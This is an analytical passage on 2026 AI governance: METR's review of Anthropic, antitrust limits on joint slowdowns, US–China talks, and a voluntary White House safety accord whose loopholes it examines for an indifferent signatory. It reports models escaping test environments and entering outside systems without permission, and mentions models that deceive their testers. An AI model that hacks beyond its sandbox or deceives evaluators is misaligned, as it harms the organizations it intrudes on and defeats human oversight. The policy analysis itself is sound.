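METR's review of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives each side some support. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator in Arthur Andersen's position would have been unlikely to say so publicly. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Although METR could embarrass Anthropic, it had no power to make the company publish the evidence or slow down.

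The charge of regulatory capture is harder to settle. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require its rivals to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He is right about the evaluators, but a rule can benefit one company and still protect the public. Some of the proposals would also burden Anthropic. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. A company that wanted rules only to protect itself would have asked for the opposite on both points. The duties Amodei proposes would also apply only near the frontier, so they would not keep small newcomers out.

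Karpf's better argument is that Anthropic still decides. It can revise or withdraw every voluntary step in the November essay, and outside evaluators can stay at the company only as long as it wants them there. Amodei seems to partly agree, since he wants the law to let outside testers block a model.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law treats a company that slows down alone differently from several that agree to slow down together, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic acted alone when it delayed its next model. If the leading developers agreed to delay theirs, customers could argue that the companies had conspired to withhold better products. Customers who win such a case can recover three times their losses, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for the most serious violations.

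A good motive is not a reliable defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding prevented shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. A pact to slow AI because racing is dangerous seems open to the same objection.

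The law still allows a good deal of cooperation. Companies may campaign together for legislation. They may usually share safety research and develop technical standards through an open process, and courts judge such collaboration by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. They can also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a plan. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to keep to the same limit, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and give participants a defence against antitrust claims.

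Altman said publicly that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, while Amodei said that some coordination would need government support. Both can be right, because a company needs no exemption to admit evaluators or delay its own model, but it might need one to agree with competitors on a maximum speed.

Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, seems to fall in between, because each company would adopt the common limits individually. A court could still infer an agreement if companies publicly invited one another to adopt the same limit and then all did so. The legal risk is greatest when a company offers to slow down on the condition that a rival does too, which is the offer a conditional cooperator would want to make. An unconditional promise is legally safer but leaves the company exposed to rivals that don't slow down. Government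 support would remove much of this difficulty, but it was uncertain in September. President Trump pushed back against the calls for a slowdown, and Parekh writes that Washington called the affair a hoax. Later that month, however, the White House sponsored an accord among the companies.

### Talks between the United States and China

None of the companies' proposals binds a Chinese developer. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei praised the channel in his November essay. The channel could help each government respond to an accident in the other's country, but it does not limit what either country's developers build.

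Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Even if both governments kept to it, the agreement would only cover military uses of AI and would not slow the training of models.

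By November *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, had published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that explosive growth in their intelligence could threaten human survival. This was some change from September, when Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having the same sort of second thoughts as the American companies. The essay suggests that Chinese leaders may see some of the same danger, which would give them their own reason to slow down if they trusted the Americans to do so. But it is no better evidence of what Chinese laboratories will do than the endorsements of 12 September were of what American laboratories would do.

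The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspectors, but it was written down, so other governments could say exactly which terms the Soviet Union had broken. The guardrails Trump described have no published text. If an American company slowed down because of them and a Chinese company did not, neither government could point to a rule that the other had violated.

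## The "morally binding" White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives of American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of commitments and one of signatures. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Trump posted the accord on his social media site that night, but no text has been published for the guardrails he discussed with Xi later that autumn.

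The accord covers the frontier models that companies already sell, as well as the AI well beyond human ability that its title suggests. This is because Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### What the companies promised

Each company agreed to put four layers of controls and audits in place. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording:

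1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
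4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them.

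The accord has no penalties, and at first it had no dates. It sets no limit on how capable a model may become or how fast a company may work. It has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks were too high, so a signatory could keep every promise in the accord and still race.

Large companies already use a similar structure for their financial accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, outside auditors and an audit committee of the board. But the law sets standards for those accounts, regulates the auditors and punishes false reports, while the accord has no such legal backing.

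### How the accord came about

The hacking clause is the most specific in the accord, and it followed embarrassing disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments.

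The government had already tried a voluntary approach in early August, when officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House and agreed on a framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy that the framework was secret. Outsiders could not hold anyone to rules they had not seen, so the September accord was an improvement in that respect.

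*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the accord was Zuckerberg's idea and came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for Xi the week before the signing. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September, and that Huang helped gather support among the guests. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. These accounts all come from unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico.

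Zuckerberg's role helps explain why the accord commits its signatories to so little. Meta had refused to sign the European code of practice a year earlier, and Huang disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. To get all three men to sign, the accord could include only what the least willing of them would accept. Zuckerberg more or less acknowledged this when he called the text "an accord that the whole industry could come to".

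Not all of the industry signed the accord, however. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had made the White House commitments of 2023. Not signing isn't necessarily a refusal, since a company can support an accord without joining it. No foreign developer signed either, so the accord doesn't cover Mistral in France or the Chinese companies that compete with the signatories.

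These gaps would matter more if the accord limited the speed of development. In the race model, careful developers lose to anyone outside the agreement who works unsafely. Under this accord, an outsider saves the expense of an audit but gains little time, so the absence of Microsoft and Amazon gives the signatories no strong reason to abandon it. The public has more reason to worry about the gaps, because a model that escapes from its test environment can do the same damage whether or not its developer signed.

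### "Morally binding" and "self-policing"

Trump told reporters that the accord would be "morally binding" and that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He didn't define either phrase, but earlier that day he had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. That made it fairly clear he meant that the companies ought to keep their word but the government would not force them to.

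He also called the document "almost like a constitution", as CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The comparison is poor because courts can strike down government actions that breach a constitution, but nobody has that power over a company that breaks the accord.

"Self-policing" could mean that each company polices itself or that the companies police one another. A company that polices only itself relies on its own conscience or self-interest. If the companies policed one another, even an indifferent signatory might lose something by cheating, as the cheats did in Han, Lenaerts and colleagues' simulations of pledges with penalties. Each of the four layers is either inside a single company or hired by it. The signatories would have a chance to examine each other's conduct only at the regular meetings they promised to hold,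 and they did not agree to report to one another or to penalize anyone.

Trump said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At the time of the signing, Vance had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

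### The dates agreed in December

For two months nothing was due, so no signatory could be called late. On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and the White House published a set of deadlines. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | What the companies agreed | What has no date |
|---|---|---|
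| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Having the full controls in operation |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Its first report |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Finishing an assessment or publishing one |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Acting on what it learns |

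The commitment on boards is the weakest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, so a company that misses the deadline can say it tried. The committee could also meet on time with little to review, because the minimum standards are due the same day and no auditor has to finish any work by then.

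The standards are "internal", so six companies could each set a different minimum. The roadmap requirement has a similar weakness, because a company could publish its roadmap on time but give itself several years to carry it out.

The deadlines still make the accord easier to check. In January 2027 watchdogs will be able to name the companies that are late, as they did after the Seoul deadline, if the companies disclose whom they have hired. As of early December no signatory had missed a deadline, because the first was still weeks away.

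### How people judged it

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" and that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was still under discussion, Basu reports. Zuckerberg also called it a start, but he described its purpose as giving customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). An audit can provide that confidence without slowing anyone down. The accord did not include the slowdown Amodei had asked for less than three weeks before.

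David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't meet his earlier challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves. The December meeting supports Amodei's view over Sacks's, since the administration found that the accord needed dates. But two months of further work have not yet produced a penalty or an outside judge.

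Outside experts were divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks. His point about the race is the strongest objection to the accord, because audits may catch mistakes that a company wants to avoid but don't change what it gains by finishing first.

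According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of news coverage, *Newsweek* criticized the word "morally", arguing that AI cannot conceive of morality and that people seldom associate the word with corporate boardrooms. The first argument is irrelevant because the accord binds executives, not their models. The second is fair, though an accord could still influence an amoral board if customers, staff or officials cared whether the company kept it.

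The Center for AI Safety covered the accord in its newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*) and stressed that the commitments were voluntary. The same issue announced Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down, which the accord does not include.

The accord may have eased the pressure on Johnson in Congress, since he could answer legislators' pleas for action on AI by pointing to an agreement he had helped inspire. Its sentence about future laws could help supporters of a bill, who can argue that the companies have already accepted the bill's contents, or opponents, who can argue that Congress should first see whether the voluntary version works.

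### What an indifferent signatory could do

Suppose that one of the six companies cares nothing for the accord and will ignore any part of it when that pays.

A signatory could satisfy the first layer by calling its existing monitoring "robust" and changing nothing. Its engineers would know, but outsiders would probably find out only after an accident, and mainly if the accident was a hack, because the hacked organization can notice the intruder and complain. A model that has learned to deceive its testers leaves no such victim. Lawsuits and lost customers after an accident would cost a signatory about as much as a company that had never signed, although a plaintiff could use the accord as evidence that the signatory knew which precautions were reasonable.

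A company could even more easily set up the internal team in name only. It could appoint three people, have them report to the executive whose product they check, and ignore their findings. Wang, Huang and colleagues found little public evidence that companies had kept a similar promise from 2023. The team would notice the neglect, and someone might resign or call a reporter. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings. People inside OpenAI had evidently done the job that the accord gives to the second layer, but their warnings did not stop the hacking. The story was bad publicity for OpenAI, but Brockman still signed the accord at the White House.

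An outside auditor is harder to ignore, but a company can choose one likely to approve its controls. The company picks and pays the auditor, and the accord does not define "independent". If a company quietly approached five firms, and each had an 80% chance of judging its controls inadequate, the chance that at least one would be satisfied would still be 67%. The auditor's task is also narrow. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the third layer as an assessment of whether the controls "are operating as intended", so a weak control would pass if it worked as the company intended.

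If the auditor found something serious, the company could keep the report secret, because the accord doesn't require anyone to publish it. METR's review of Anthropic shows that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding, but a company that feared such a finding could insist on a contract with tighter limits on publication. The company's main risk is that a respected auditor resigns in public. It could reduce that risk by hiring a little-known auditor with few other clients.

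The board committee could meet once, hear a reassuring summary and do nothing more. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can decide who sits on the board that oversees him. Musk has similar control of SpaceX. But this layer could also be the most dangerous one to neglect, because under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who ignored clear warnings about a central risk to the business. Shareholders seldom win, but a written warning from an auditor would make it hard for a director to claim ignorance, and directors care about their own money and reputations even when the company is indifferent.

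The four layers are also less independent than they look. If each had an independent 50% chance of catching a dangerous fault, only about one fault in 16 would get past all of them. But the team, the auditor and the committee all depend on what the company's managers let them see. If the managers hide a fault from the team, the other two will probably miss it too. In the worst case, the four layers together catch no more than the first would alone.

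### Who would judge a failure

Neither the accord nor the December statement names anyone to decide whether a company has broken its word. The task force is the obvious candidate, but it has no published criteria. One of its vice chairs at the December meeting was Emil Michael of the Defense Department, which still had its risk label on Anthropic. Without written criteria, officials could excuse a company they liked or condemn one that had annoyed them. This would weaken the deterrent, because the safest course for a signatory might be to stay on good terms with the administration, regardless of how good the company's controls were.

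The government has leverage over developers, as its measures against Anthropic showed. But Trump had promised not to stifle the industry, and he described the competition with China as a race with no "second place", so a signatory would have reason to doubt that he would punish a leading American developer for a late audit.

Existing law could punish some breaches. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. Both remedies deal with false statements, so a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor would be taking a real risk, but one that hired a lenient auditor and truthfully announced the appointment would not. An indifferent signatory would therefore do best to comply in the least demanding way available, since it would gain little from open defiance.

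In the first worked example of the race model, only an expected penalty could deter cheating, and the accord itself adds nothing to that penalty. Any deterrent has to come from outside the accord, such as from a whistleblower, a customer or a court, and most of these could have acted before September.

### What changes for a signatory that wants to comply

The accord is more useful to a company that wanted these controls anyway. Its safety staff can now show a reluctant product team the chief executive's signature and a date. Its managers can pay for an audit knowing that five competitors have promised to do the same.

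The amount of extra work the accord requires varies a good deal between companies. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. OpenAI had a board committee on safety, and Anthropic had announced in September that it would admit outside evaluators. The common minimum probably requires more extra work from xAI, which was late even with its safety framework.

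The promise to meet regularly is also useful, because engineers from the six companies can compare how their models got out of test environments and which controls would have stopped them. Antitrust law generally allows this kind of cooperation, so the companies can start without waiting for Congress.

The accord helps much less when caution would put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in a model just before its release, while a competitor is about to launch a better one. The company has promised to fix the fault, but no company has promised to delay a release until a fault is fixed. A conditional cooperator would want assurance that its competitor would also wait, but under the accord it knows only that the competitor has an auditor too.

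A willing company may learn little about its rivals even from seeing them meet the deadlines. Suppose it thinks a rival is equally likely to be sincere or indifferent. Because hiring an auditor is cheap, it expects 80% of indifferent companies to do so on time, compared with 95% of sincere ones. If the rival meets the deadline, the chance that it is sincere rises only from 50% to 54%. If the rival misses it, the chance falls to 20%. Missing the December dates could therefore reduce trust among the signatories much more than meeting them would increase it.

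Published audit results would be better evidence, because a company with weak controls can hire an auditor more easily than it can get a good report from a strict one. If 80% of sincere companies and 30% of indifferent ones could get a good report, publishing one would raise the same 50% to about 73%. That is above the two-thirds needed for safe work in the second worked example of the race model. The signatories have not agreed to publish any results.
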